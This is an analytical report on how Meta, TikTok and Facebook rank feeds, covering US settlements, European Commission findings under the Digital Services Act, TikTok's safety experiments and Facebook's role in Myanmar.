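In *The First Amendment Problems With Meta's $17 Billion Deal*, Kosseff (2026) considers the settlement an example of "jawboning", in which officials press a company into restrictions that they couldn't lawfully impose. Meta agreed to hide like counts, although a federal appeals court had blocked a California rule on them the year before because the state had less restrictive ways to protect children's mental health. Kosseff doubts that Meta consented freely, since it had warned that the litigation could expose it to liability of up to $1.4 trillion. He also argues that Meta can't give away the rights of its users, including adults who may lose their anonymity when the company checks ages.

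Supporters of the lawsuits answer that the states sued over Meta's own conduct. In April 2026 Massachusetts' highest court held that Section 230 does not automatically shield companies from claims about how they design and run their products. A night-time block or a pause after 15 minutes also works the same way whatever the posts contain. The New Mexico jury punished Meta for misleading people about safety, and that finding doesn't depend on whether ranking counts as editing. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who worries about the settlement's effects on speech, told Jackson that the constitutional questions are largely closed because the parties agreed to it. She wasn't sure that even users whose speech it restricts could challenge it.

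These replies are strongest for false statements and time limits, and weakest for the ranking score. Choosing how to weight predicted clicks and viewing times is a value judgement, as critics of engagement ranking have insisted for years, though one could argue that the resulting score expresses no opinion because it only reflects what users do. The critics' point now helps Meta's lawyers, because a judgement about what deserves attention looks a lot like an editor's.

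### What the European Commission asked for

European regulators have addressed the ranking more directly. On 10 July 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook broke the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law that requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. It had already reached a similar view of TikTok. In *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), the Commission says that its investigators examined Meta's risk assessments, internal data and documents, as well as the scientific research.

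The Commission first objected that Meta's risk assessment did not properly examine how personalised recommendations, autoplay and infinite scroll affect users' physical and mental well-being. It also said Meta disregarded available information about how long minors use the apps at night, and about how optimising formats such as reels and stories could lead to compulsive use.

It then found Meta's remedies inadequate. Users can easily dismiss the time-management tools, including those on by default for teenagers, and the tools don't meaningfully reduce use. Parental controls work only for parents with enough time and technical skill. This criticism of parental controls applies in part to the American settlement, which stops teenagers from lifting their limits themselves but relies on parents to decide whether the limits stay in place.

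| | New Mexico order | Settlement with the states | Commission's preliminary view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on time | 90 hours a month | Two hours a day, and a night-time block | Effective screen-time breaks |
| Autoplay | Unchanged | Teenagers can turn it off | Off by default |
| Infinite scroll | Unchanged | Unchanged | Off by default |
| Ranking | Unchanged | Optional home feed without personalisation | "Less engagement-oriented" |

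The Commission's demands are not yet binding, and Meta can examine the evidence and reply before any decision. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue. *Press-Release Governance* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) calls the legal basis "contestable" and says the announcement is better understood as strategy and symbolism.

It is also hard to test whether a recommender system is "less engagement-oriented". Meta could lower the weight on viewing time and raise the weight on comments, as Facebook in effect did in 2018, and truthfully say it had stopped maximising time. It could add a survey-based prediction, as YouTube has, without disclosing how much the prediction counts. To enforce the demand, the Commission would have to either specify which predictions should count for less, and by how much, or set a target for compulsive use itself and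 let Meta find weights that meet it.

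## TikTok: screen-time tools, repeated content and the European findings

The European Commission has been more specific with TikTok than with Meta. In November 2026 it suggested that TikTok stop using viewing time to choose which videos to recommend. By then TikTok had spent five years adding safeguards, including a screen-time prompt, a limit on runs of similar videos and a button that resets the feed, but its ranking system still learned from how long people watched. TikTok's record is therefore a good test of whether safeguards can work while the recommender keeps optimising for the same thing.

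### How watching counts as a vote

TikTok's main screen is the "For You" feed, an endless series of full-screen videos that the recommender system picks for each user. In December 2021 The New York Times described a leaked internal document, "TikTok Algo 101", in which engineers explained the ranking to other staff. It contained this simplified formula:

score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

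P is the predicted probability of an action, E(playtime) is the number of seconds the system expects this user to watch, and each V is the value TikTok gives to that behaviour. This is the usual weighted sum, except that one term is an amount of time. According to the Times, the engineers said TikTok had chosen retention and time spent as the measures to raise to gain daily users.

TikTok's real weights are not public, so this example uses invented ones: 1 for a like, 2 for a comment, 0.02 for each second of viewing and 0.1 for a play.

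| | P(like) | P(comment) | Expected seconds | P(play) | Score | Score without playtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 0.10 | 0.01 | 8 | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Video about loneliness | 0.02 | 0.01 | 25 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.13 |

The user is five times as likely to press "like" on the recipe, but the video about loneliness ranks first because she will probably watch it for longer. Without the playtime term, the recipe would rank first. If she does watch the loneliness video for longer, the system logs another long view, predicts more viewing time for similar videos and shows her more of them. She has influenced what she is shown without deciding to, and perhaps without noticing.

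A full-screen feed makes it easy to measure how long a person watches each video. Facebook can show several posts at once, so its software has to guess which one a person is looking at. TikTok shows one video at a time, so it can attribute all the viewing time to that video. It can also use each swipe away as a signal. If Narayanan is right that TikTok users actively engage with a little over 5 per cent of recommended videos, 100 videos produce about five deliberate reactions and 100 viewing times.

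The videos are also short. In one of the state lawsuits against TikTok, Kentucky's investigators calculated that a user could watch 260 in under 35 minutes, or about one every eight seconds, according to NPR's *Inside the TikTok documents* (2024). They chose 260 because TikTok's own research had found that watching that many was enough to form a habit. They also said that an average user was likely to become addicted in that time, but TikTok's figure doesn't support this because it is for forming a habit, not an addiction.

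TikTok can also adjust its ranking based on what a video shows. According to the same Kentucky documents, an internal report found too many "not attractive subjects" in the main feed, and the company changed its algorithm to give people it considered attractive more exposure. Illinois, which is also suing TikTok, argues that the recommender system doesn't express anything because it optimises for engagement regardless of subject matter. But favouring attractive people takes some account of subject matter, so the document may help TikTok's free-speech defence.

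### Screen-time prompts

TikTok offers a prompt that appears after 60 minutes of use in a day. In a test, it reduced average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, a fall of 1.4 per cent. The result would be the same if about three average users in every hundred stopped at 60 minutes and everyone else ignored the prompt. The prompt did little for users as a group, though some people may have found it very useful, which an average can't show.

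NPR found these figures in Kentucky's complaint, along with a project manager's description of the tool's aim as "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage." The manager had also written, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." TikTok might have been content with the figures because a team that judges a timer by press coverage can call it a success even if nobody watches less. The state alleged that TikTok did not revisit the problem after the test.

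This material comes from lawsuits that fourteen attorneys general filed against TikTok in October 2024, after an investigation of more than two years. They blacked out the most sensitive passages, but *TikTok has known about how the app can harm teens and preteens* (Allyn, 2024) reports that journalists at Kentucky Public Radio could read the Kentucky passages by copying them into another document. TikTok replied that the material was made up of misleading, cherry-picked quotations and outdated documents taken out of context. That is a fair caution about the project manager's remarks, since colleagues may have had other aims. It is a weaker answer to the test result, which TikTok would need a later and better result to rebut.

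The European Commission reached a similar view of the time-management tools in February 2026, saying they were easy to dismiss and introduced little friction. A prompt interrupts a person once, and then the feed goes back to showing the videos she is most likely to keep watching.

### "Dispersion" and the users who did not get it

In December 2021 TikTok announced that it was testing ways to avoid recommending clusters of similar videos that could be harmful when viewed repeatedly. The subjects included sadness, loneliness and extreme dieting. TikTok calls this approach "dispersion". The software has to recognise which videos share a theme, then spread them out or replace some of them.

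Spreading similar videos out doesn't necessarily make them rare. If a rule allows one video in five to be about extreme dieting, someone who watches 400 videos in an evening could still see 80 dieting videos. The Commission raised this kind of objection in November 2026, when it said that TikTok's efforts to diversify the feed did not sufficiently reduce how often people saw similar content.

TikTok should have much better evidence on this than the Commission does, because it ran an experiment. In August 2026 Bloomberg reported on a confidential internal document showing that TikTok had kept the new protection from about 10 per cent of its American users, an estimated 15 million people including children, to measure how the protection affected engagement. TikTok had told the public about the protection but had not disclosed that some users would not get it. The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety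 fix from 15 million US users “by design”* summarises the report and notes TikTok's response that it is committed to user safety.

Carville (2026), the Bloomberg reporter who broke the story, later reported that two senators, Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal, had called the decision "depraved". The senators wrote to TikTok asking for the complete results, the number of minors in each group and every measure it had used (US Senate, 2026). They also asked whether the company had ever declined to introduce a safety feature because of its effect on engagement, and gave it until 1 September to reply.

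The experiment can be defended, because a holdout group is the ordinary way to find out whether a change works and nobody could know beforehand that dispersion would help. It might have replaced videos about sadness with something worse, or led people to search for videos about sadness themselves. Google and Microsoft also learned about slow effects by giving some people a worse service for months. If companies could never withhold a safeguard from anyone, many of their safeguards would go untested, including some as weak as the 60-minute prompt.

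But the defence depends on what TikTok was trying to learn. Pixel Envy's *A TikTok A/B Test Proves It Is Responsible for What Users See*, a blogger's commentary on the Bloomberg report, points out that Google tries new features on a small group first. TikTok gave this one to 90 per cent of users, which suggests it already expected the change to be an improvement. The company's internal report also listed being able to measure the effect on daily active users and "core metrics" as a consideration. In a medical trial, doctors may withhold a treatment if they are uncertain whether it works, the patients have consented and an independent committee can stop the trial early. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that TikTok's users had any of these protections.

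The size of the group is also hard to justify. Suppose half of all users open TikTok on a given day. By the usual statistical standards, a company could detect a change of about 0.4 percentage points in that share with a holdout group of 150,000, and about 0.04 points with a group of 15 million. It needs the larger group only if it cares about very small losses of daily users. A large group would also help it detect rare harms, if it counted them.

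TikTok seems to have accepted part of this criticism privately. In 2023 it reviewed the account of a teenager in the holdout group who had died, then recommended withholding the safeguard from far fewer people for a shorter time, according to Biometric Update's *TikTok gave children placebo safety controls in undisclosed experiments, New York alleges*. The article adds that the review doesn't by itself establish that TikTok caused the death.

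### "Not interested", and a refresh that sometimes did nothing

Users who dislike their recommendations can press "not interested" on a video or reset their feed with Algo Refresh, which TikTok introduced in March 2023. The Commission found that "not interested" stops working after a while and that a refresh helps only briefly.

The Commission's preliminary view is that TikTok's algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to the "not interested" button, according to Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*. Someone who presses the button once and then watches five more videos on the same subject has given the system one signal against the subject and five in favour. Mozilla found that the same button on YouTube prevented only 11 per cent of unwanted recommendations, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to TikTok.

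New York's attorney general, Letitia James, alleges that Algo Refresh reset recommendations for only 200 videos, after which TikTok began to use the person's earlier history again. At the pace Kentucky's investigators assumed, a person would watch 200 videos in about 27 minutes.

According to the same complaint, which a court unsealed on 7 October 2026, TikTok gave some users a version of the tool that did nothing. It put more than 19,000 users in a placebo group before the launch, more than 28,000 in April 2023 and more than 16,000 in May. That is over 63,000 placements, though some people may have been in more than one test. These users believed they had reset their feeds. TikTok compared their time spent and the advertising revenue they generated with the same measures for people who had the working tool.

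The Straits Times' *New York alleges TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment* reports that a product manager for digital well-being objected at the time. "This feature is about algorithm transparency and control," the manager wrote. "A placebo group completely conflicts with that." Another employee defended the method as a common way to test products. TikTok says it regularly tests new features in real-world use and that the lawsuit mischaracterises Algo Refresh. These remain allegations, and TikTok has broadly denied New York's case.

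A placebo group is scientifically useful because it separates the effect of a reset from the effect of believing that one has happened. But the ethical objection is stronger here than with the dispersion experiment, because these users had sought help with their recommendations and TikTok pretended to give it, while the 15 million people without dispersion had not asked for anything. TikTok could have learned most of what it needed by delaying the launch for some users, who would then have known that they had no reset button.

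### Parental controls and the feed without personalisation

TikTok lets parents limit their children's use to between 40 minutes and two hours a day. A limit that a parent controls can stay in force, whereas a teenager can dismiss a prompt. But such controls depend on parents having the time and skill to use them, an objection the Commission raised in February and again in its findings on Meta. They also don't affect what a child sees during the permitted time.

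A feed without personalisation goes further, because the system no longer learns from the user's viewing time. EU law requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that isn't based on profiling, and TikTok's version shows popular videos instead of ones picked for the user. But users have to find the setting and keep choosing a duller feed, and evidence from other platforms suggests that most won't. Only 1.1 per cent of teenage Instagram users had tried its daily limit. On X, where the alternative feed is a tab on the main screen, 24 per cent of the people in the switching experiment were already using it. How many people use TikTok's version probably depends as much on where the company puts the setting as on what people want.

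### What the Digital Services Act requires

The DSA's most demanding rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Companies that run these services must assess the "systemic risks" their services create, including serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being and to the protection of minors. They must do this once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on risk, and they must consider how the design of their recommender systems contributes. The rule on launches became important in 2024 with TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching.

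The companies must then reduce the risks they find with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. The law lists changes to a recommender system among the possible measures but doesn't say which signals a company may use. The platform chooses a remedy first, and the Commission then judges whether it works. A company can therefore break the law by failing to study a risk properly, or by studying it and then relying on weak safeguards, and the Commission has accused TikTok of both.

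The European Commission opened its investigation into TikTok in February 2024. *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor“, míní EK*, from the Czech public broadcaster ČT24, sets out the sequence. The Commission issued preliminary findings on researchers' access to data in October 2025, and closed the part about advertising two months later when TikTok made binding commitments. In 2026 it issued findings on addictive design in February, the protection of minors in July and the recommender system in November.

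### February 2026: the features around the feed

On 6 February the European Commission objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and what it called a highly personalised recommender system. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) says that constantly rewarding users with new content can put them into "autopilot mode" and may lead to compulsive behaviour. In the Commission's view, TikTok had not adequately assessed this risk and had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how much time minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it.

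TikTok almost certainly had this information, because any app with user accounts records when people open it. A company trying to increase daily users wants frequent visits, so the Commission was in effect asking TikTok to treat some of its best commercial results as warning signs.

The Commission suggested that TikTok gradually disable infinite scroll, add effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender system, but didn't say how. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every means available, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*. He interviewed Cecilia Isola, a researcher at a foundation in Italy, who thought the Commission was unlikely to accept any changes because it had already judged TikTok's existing measures, including screen-time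 limits, insufficient.

### November 2026: the recommender itself

The preliminary findings of 6 November were about how the feed ranks videos. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach of Digital Services Act* describes a "rabbit hole" effect, in which the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. *Comisia Europeană constată preliminar că feed-ul „For You” al TikTok încalcă prevederile*, from the Romanian news site Calea Europeană, explains that if someone repeatedly watches or likes videos about weight loss, for example, the system treats this as a sign of interest and recommends more.

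Investigators studied about 20,000 videos and internal TikTok documents and data, and consulted psychologists, psychiatrists and specialists in system design. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that they deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips. One official called this the "least harmful" category. According to the Commission, the harm comes from seeing hundreds or thousands of such videos in a row.

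This choice protects the Commission from the charge that it wants to censor posts. Ordinary moderation can't solve the problem, because a moderator or classifier that judges one video at a time will correctly pass every "what I eat in a day" clip, and a person with an eating disorder will still see 300 of them. Only software that analyses the whole sequence can detect the pattern. But it must also distinguish harmful sequences from helpful ones, since a lonely teenager may feel less alone watching videos by other lonely people.

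Outsiders can't yet assess the evidence for harm because the Commission has kept its testing methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them. One official said the team had enough information without access to the exact algorithm. That is plausible if the aim is to show that the feed repeats itself, because investigators can count the videos. To show that repetition makes people ill, they would ideally compare similar users whose feeds differed only in how repetitive they were. The Commission couldn't run that experiment, but TikTok did, with about 15 million Americans in one group and roughly nine times as many in the other. A short survey of both groups' moods would have been very informative.

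Officials said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged the engagement-based recommender system of a major social media platform, and to their knowledge the first such enforcement action anywhere. The claim depends on the word "directly", because the February findings and the July findings on Meta also mentioned recommendations. According to Khaleej Times' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026), an official told AFP that the February action concerned features such as notifications, while the November action concerned the algorithm.

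TikTok rejected these findings too. According to NDTV Profit, the company said the Commission had made "fundamentally inaccurate" statements that distorted how the platform works, and that users have "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. The Commission must also consult a board of national regulators before reaching a decision.

Preliminary findings set out the Commission's case before it has heard the company's full defence and made a ruling. The case was still at that stage on 11 November 2026. The maximum fine is 6 per cent of worldwide annual revenue, as it is for Meta. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, doesn't publish its revenue, but it reportedly hoped for as much as $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum near $11 billion. If fined, TikTok could go to court.

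### Whether removing viewing time would work

For TikTok's ranking, the Commission proposes relying more on what users explicitly say they want, disabling viewing time as a signal for recommendations, making the controls easier to find and use, and testing the algorithm regularly. Disabling viewing time is the most radical of these remedies, and an auditor could check it in the code, unlike a requirement to be "less engagement-oriented".

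Learning only from active reactions would take away most of TikTok's information about its users. Narayanan estimates that users would not actively react to about 95 of every 100 recommended videos. Recommendations would become less accurate, especially for people who never react, and those people might leave for Instagram or YouTube. The loss of information would also be greatest for new users, whose tastes TikTok now learns from their first few dozen swipes.

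Rabbit holes could persist after the change. In the Commission's example, the person watches or likes videos about weight loss, and a system that learned only from likes would still send her more. The change could also create new problems, as Facebook's did in 2018, when it shifted from passive viewing towards comments and reshares and ended up rewarding arguments. Using people's stated preferences would avoid some of this, but TikTok would have to ask for them in a way that got people to answer.

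The Commission's wording would stop TikTok from using viewing time to choose a video, but apparently not from using time spent on the app to choose between versions of the ranking. Engineers could remove viewing time from the score, test fifty new sets of weights and launch whichever kept people on the app longest. The ranking would then still favour absorbing videos, though less precisely. To prevent that, a regulator would have to examine TikTok's launch decisions as well as its formula.

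Despite these difficulties, the Commission may still be right to focus on the signal. The prompt, the "not interested" button and the refresh all left it in place, and the available evidence suggests that their effects were small or brief. The evidence on dispersion is less clear because TikTok hasn't made the results public.

### Alabama, New York and the proposed KIDS Act

American states have mostly asked for limits on use. On 25 September 2026, three days before a trial was due to start in Montgomery, TikTok settled with Alabama, which had accused it of trapping children in "filter bubbles" of increasingly intense content. It was TikTok's first settlement with a state in this litigation, and at least 27 other states and Washington, DC, had brought similar cases. Khaleej Times' *TikTok faces stricter age checks, new usage limits under Alabama settlement* (2026) notes that the trial would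 have offered a rare look inside the company.

Many of the terms match those Meta had accepted a month earlier, including the two-hour daily limit, the pauses, the night-time block and stricter age checks. Only one term affects the ranking, and accounts of it conflict. CBS News' *TikTok settles Alabama lawsuit over youth safety concerns* describes a feed without personalisation as an option for teenagers, but it is the default in the state's list of terms, reproduced in Digital Trends' *TikTok agrees to daily usage limits for teens* (2026). A default would reach nearly all teenagers at first, while an option might reach a few per cent.

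Alabama gets $116.2 million from TikTok up front and another $183.8 million if 40 other attorneys general settle with the company within a set period, according to *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (Keller, 2026). This gives Alabama's officials a financial reason to persuade attorneys general in other states to accept similar terms, including those who might have wanted changes to the ranking or a trial that made documents public. Keller thinks TikTok goes further here in using government power than Meta does in its own settlement, which pays states more if Meta's competitors accept similar rules.

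New York has legislated more directly. From 25 January 2027, its rules will restrict personalised feeds and night-time notifications for anyone under 18 unless a parent consents. In September 2026, the European Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would bar platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Officials said the TikTok investigation had directly inspired that provision.

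| | Status in November 2026 | Who it covers | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama settlement | Agreed | Teenagers in Alabama | A feed without personalisation, as an option or by default |
| New York's rules | Final, in force from January 2027 | Under-18s in New York | Personalised feeds restricted without a parent's consent |
| Commission's November findings | Preliminary | TikTok's users in the EU | More weight on stated preferences, no use of viewing time |
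| KIDS Act | Proposal | Children in the EU | Engagement can't be the only signal |

A Commission official said, correctly, that the Alabama settlement "does not go as deep" into the recommender system as the November findings. But the settlement binds TikTok now, while the company can contest the findings for years. TikTok may also end up ranking content quite differently in different places. New investors took over its American business in January 2026, and Tama Leaver, a professor of internet studies, told Stokel-Walker that there is already no single TikTok.

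The KIDS Act would apply to every platform, so it would ease the fear that a company that gives up engagement signals will lose children to its rivals. But it would restrict only ranking that relies "solely" on engagement. A platform that ranked by viewing time, likes and comments could add one survey question, give the answer 1 per cent of the weight and truthfully say that it no longer relied on engagement alone. YouTube has used surveys for years and would probably comply without changing anything. To make the rule effective, legislators would have to specify how much weight the other signals must have, or require platforms to show that children's recommendations change when children say what they want.

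## Launching before assessing the risk: Facebook in Myanmar and TikTok Lite

Companies made most of the fixes described so far years after releasing the product. This is the usual order in the software industry, and Facebook once summed it up in the motto "move fast and break things". Mark Zuckerberg dropped it in 2014, but engineers reportedly still described it as their motto in 2021, according to Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022), a study of Facebook's part in the persecution of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Myanmar.

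### Why companies release first

Facebook can change its feed for everyone by updating its servers, and reverse the change the same afternoon, whereas a carmaker that finds a fault in its brakes has to recall the cars. A three-month study before launch therefore looks difficult to justify when mistakes seem easy to undo. A company that delays may also lose the market, because the first social network to sign up most of a country is hard to displace.

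The study might not find much anyway. Like other short tests, it would miss harms that develop slowly. It could also miss misuse, because people have little reason to misuse a feature until it has a large audience.

Safety staff may join a project only after the product team has built it and set a launch date. The product team can then cite a test in which usage rose, while the safety staff have to prove that the product will harm people who haven't used it yet. In *Our Progress Addressing Challenges and Innovating Responsibly* (2021), Facebook acknowledged that it used to address safety too late in product development and made improvements only in response to specific abuses. It said it had since put safety specialists on product teams and begun reviewing products for possible abuse before release.

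There is a serious case for launching before assessing the risk, because some harms are hard to predict. Nobody could have listed in advance all the misleading headlines that publishers would write for a feed ranked by clicks. A company that watches its users closely and corrects mistakes within days may do less harm than one that spends a year on predictions and gets half of them wrong. Waiting also delays the benefits, and after decades of censorship, people in Myanmar had good reasons to want Facebook quickly.

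An invented example shows how much this defence depends on speed. Suppose a feature brings people benefits worth 10 a month, and assessing it first would delay it by three months, at a cost of 30. There is a 10 per cent chance that the feature has a serious fault, which would do harm worth 100 a month, and the assessment would catch half of such faults. If the company would otherwise take *t* months to notice and correct the fault, the assessment prevents on average

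0.10 × 0.5 × 100 × t = 5t

of harm. If the company would correct the fault within a week, the assessment prevents harm worth about 1 and isn't worth the delay. The two costs are equal at six months. If correction would take five years, the assessment prevents harm worth 300, ten times the cost of waiting.

The calculation also assumes that the harm ends when the company corrects the fault, which is false if people have died. For slow harms, *t* is long because nobody notices them for years. If the company doesn't measure the experience of the people harmed, its figures show zero harm and nothing prompts a correction. Facebook's record in Myanmar shows all these problems.

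### Millions of users and a handful of reviewers

About 0.23 per cent of Myanmar's population used the internet in 2011, at the end of almost fifty years of military rule. By 2017, 26 per cent did. Smartphones generally came with Facebook installed, and shop owners often set up accounts for their customers. In July 2016 Facebook and a government telecoms agency launched Free Basics and Facebook Flex, which let people use a simple version of the site without paying for data. Amnesty says many people used Facebook as their main source of news, their search engine and their marketplace.

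Facebook hired Burmese speakers far more slowly. Stecklow (2018) reported in *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar*, a Reuters investigation, that in 2014 the company had one Burmese-speaking content reviewer, a contractor in Dublin. A second started in early 2015. At an outsourced moderation centre in Manila, reviewers of posts from Myanmar spoke English, and one recalled having to answer, "I don't know the language." CPBF, a British media campaign group, summarises the Reuters findings and says Facebook had four Burmese speakers for 7 million users later in 2015.

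Facebook had more than 60 Myanmar-language reviewers by June 2018, according to Global Voices. Warofka (2018), a Facebook manager, wrote in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* that the company had 99 by November.

| | Facebook users in Myanmar | Burmese-speaking reviewers | Users per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Hundreds of thousands | 1 | Hundreds of thousands |
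| 2015 | 7 million | 4 | 1.75 million |
| 2016 | 10 million | Not public | Unknown |
| June 2018 | About 20 million | Over 60 | About 330,000 |
| November 2018 | About 20 million | 99 | About 200,000 |

Facebook has never disclosed how many it had in August 2017, when Myanmar's security forces began a campaign of ethnic cleansing against the Rohingya. The forces killed thousands of people and drove more than 700,000 into Bangladesh.

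Software couldn't make up for the missing reviewers. Most people in Myanmar typed in Zawgyi, a font that encodes Burmese letters differently from Unicode, the international standard, so the same insult could reach Facebook's classifiers as two different strings. Warofka acknowledged that this made harmful posts harder to detect automatically and harder for users to report. In the last quarter of 2017, Facebook itself found only 13 per cent of the posts it acted on for hate speech in Myanmar.

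Facebook could have afforded more reviewers. It made a net profit of $15.9 billion in 2017. If each reviewer cost $50,000 a year, a hundred of them would have cost $5 million, which is less than three hours' profit. Facebook operates in more than 150 countries and might have needed similar teams elsewhere, but a hundred such teams would have cost about 3 per cent of its profit. A former employee told Amnesty that the company staffed only the countries it considered "important".

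### The warnings

Amnesty International compiled warnings from a television documentary, a book by the journalists Sheera Frenkel and Cecilia Kang, and interviews with activists. The main ones are below.

| Date | Who warned Facebook | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | Htaike Htaike Aung of MIDO, a Myanmar technology NGO | Raised hate speech with Facebook's director of global public policy |
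| October 2013 | Htaike Htaike Aung | Repeated her concerns to several policy executives |
| November 2013 | Aela Callan, a journalist and academic | Urged a vice-president at Facebook's headquarters to take hate speech in Myanmar seriously |
| March 2014 | Matt Schissler, an academic in Yangon | Described dehumanising posts and doctored photographs to six employees |
| July 2014 | NGO workers | Tried to alert Facebook to rumours before riots in Mandalay |
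| March 2015 | Matt Schissler | Told staff that posts were getting people killed and that Facebook could contribute to a genocide |
| May 2015 | David Madden, founder of Phandeeyar, a Myanmar technology organisation | Said Facebook could play the part that radio had played in Rwanda's genocide |
| September 2015 | Several local groups | Said Facebook wasn't properly enforcing its rules |
| November 2016 | A local digital rights activist | Warned that Facebook could contribute to mass violence |
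| January 2017 | David Madden and Victoire Rio, a researcher | Said the systems for removing dangerous posts didn't work |
| June 2017 | Victoire Rio | Asked for a much better way to report emergencies |

Most of these accounts come from the people who gave the warnings. Facebook told Amnesty it couldn't discuss the period before 2017 because of litigation. But BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), which Facebook commissioned, also says civil society groups had been raising concerns since 2012.

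During the Mandalay riots, Facebook staff responded faster to a block on the site than to the violence. A viral post had falsely accused two Muslim men of raping a Buddhist woman. As tensions rose, NGO workers wrote to Facebook staff in a private group but got no reply, even after people had been killed. On the third day of the riots, the authorities blocked Facebook. Schissler contacted the company about the block and got an immediate reply.

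After July 2014, Facebook could no longer claim that this kind of harm was unforeseeable, because it had already happened and people with local knowledge had explained it. Yet Facebook launched its free-data services two years later, 14 months after Madden had compared the platform to Rwandan radio. People in Myanmar had adopted Facebook largely on their own in the early years, but the company chose to launch these services and could have assessed them using evidence it already had.

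In 2016 Facebook also brought Instant Articles to Myanmar, a programme that paid publishers for articles people read inside Facebook. The more clicks and views an article drew, the more its publisher earned. In 2015, established news organisations ran six of the ten websites in Myanmar with the most engagement on Facebook, but they ran two in 2017 and none in 2018. Rio told Amnesty that many of the clickbait sites that replaced them spread claims about Muslims, such as that they were hiding weapons in mosques, and that some of the sites' owners only wanted to make money. A successful site could earn ten times the average salary.

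### What the UN and Facebook's own assessors found

In March 2018 Marzuki Darusman, the head of a UN fact-finding mission, said social media had played a "determining role" in Myanmar, where "social media is Facebook", Time reported. The mission's report that August was more restrained, calling the role of social media "significant" and Facebook "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate", according to Euronews (2018). It also called for an independent examination of how far Facebook posts had led to real-world discrimination and violence.

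The UN investigators tested Facebook's response themselves by reporting to the company a post that called a human rights defender a "national traitor" and drew comments demanding his death. Facebook replied four times that the post didn't break its rules. It removed the post several weeks later, after the investigators raised it with a contact at the company. By then users had shared the post more than 1,000 times, and months later the investigators found at least 16 copies still circulating.

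BSR, a non-profit that advises companies on social responsibility, consulted about 60 people for its assessment between May and September 2018. They mostly thought Facebook's rules were adequate but poorly enforced. BSR noted that Facebook had no staff or office in Myanmar, though it also heard that local employees could be at risk from the government. It warned that Facebook's link to human rights violations "should not be overestimated", because that might draw attention away from the state's failure to meet its legal duty to protect people.

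That is a fair reminder of who did the killing, but it doesn't address the company's own decisions. *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), a commentary on the international law blog Opinio Juris, calls the assessment "anodyne" and says its findings differ from the admission of fault that news outlets had reported.

Neither BSR nor the UN mission examined Facebook's ranking. Chris Sidoti, a member of the mission, told Amnesty that the mission had no information about how the algorithms worked. BSR recommended that Facebook research how hate speech spread in Myanmar, a question BSR's assessment had not answered.

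### Hosting hateful posts and recommending them

Facebook hosts a post by storing it and letting people find it. It recommends a post by ranking it higher in someone's feed or suggesting it to someone who doesn't follow the author. Better moderation addresses the hosting of harmful posts, but reducing how often Facebook recommends them may require changes to the ranking. The UN mission and Reuters left little doubt that Facebook hosted a great deal of incitement and was slow to remove it.

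Amnesty goes further, concluding that Facebook's algorithms "proactively amplified" hatred of the Rohingya and that the company substantially contributed to the abuses. Amnesty's strongest evidence about Myanmar is an internal Facebook document from November 2020. Staff had investigated a video by U Wirathu, an anti-Rohingya monk whom Facebook had banned in 2018, and found that more than 70 per cent of its views came from "chaining", in which Facebook automatically plays another video when one ends. The staff concluded that "we are actively recommending divisive and inciting content".

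This shows that Facebook was recommending incitement in 2020, but not how much it had done so in 2017. According to the same document, chaining accounted for 53 per cent of the time people in Myanmar spent on video. Views and time aren't directly comparable, but the figures suggest that the monk's video depended on recommendations somewhat more than videos in general did. A system that automatically plays whatever people are likely to watch will sometimes play incitement, even if it doesn't favour hatred in particular.

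The best evidence from before the atrocities comes from stickers that Facebook released after the Mandalay riots to support a local peace campaign called Panzagar, or "flower speech". People could post the stickers, which had slogans such as "Think before you share", under hateful messages. Schissler said that Facebook's algorithms counted each sticker as a sign that someone was enjoying the post, and that the stickers therefore made hateful posts more popular. A ranking based on engagement would have this effect, but the claim is based on activists' observations, and no one has published measurements.

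The stickers also illustrate the case for releasing first, which relies on companies quickly correcting problems after launch. The campaigners meant well, and a review before launch might easily have approved the idea. Once activists noticed the problem, engineers could have stopped counting the stickers in the ranking, but Amnesty's account mentions no such correction.

Other documents show that Facebook knew about the general problem. According to a 2016 internal presentation, its recommendation tools were responsible for 64 per cent of the times people joined extremist groups. That research concerned German political groups, and some of those people might have found the groups anyway. In August 2019 an employee wrote that there was "compelling evidence" that virality, recommendations and optimising for engagement helped hate speech to flourish. Facebook's 2018 change to "meaningful social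 interactions" came too late to explain the events of 2017 in Myanmar.

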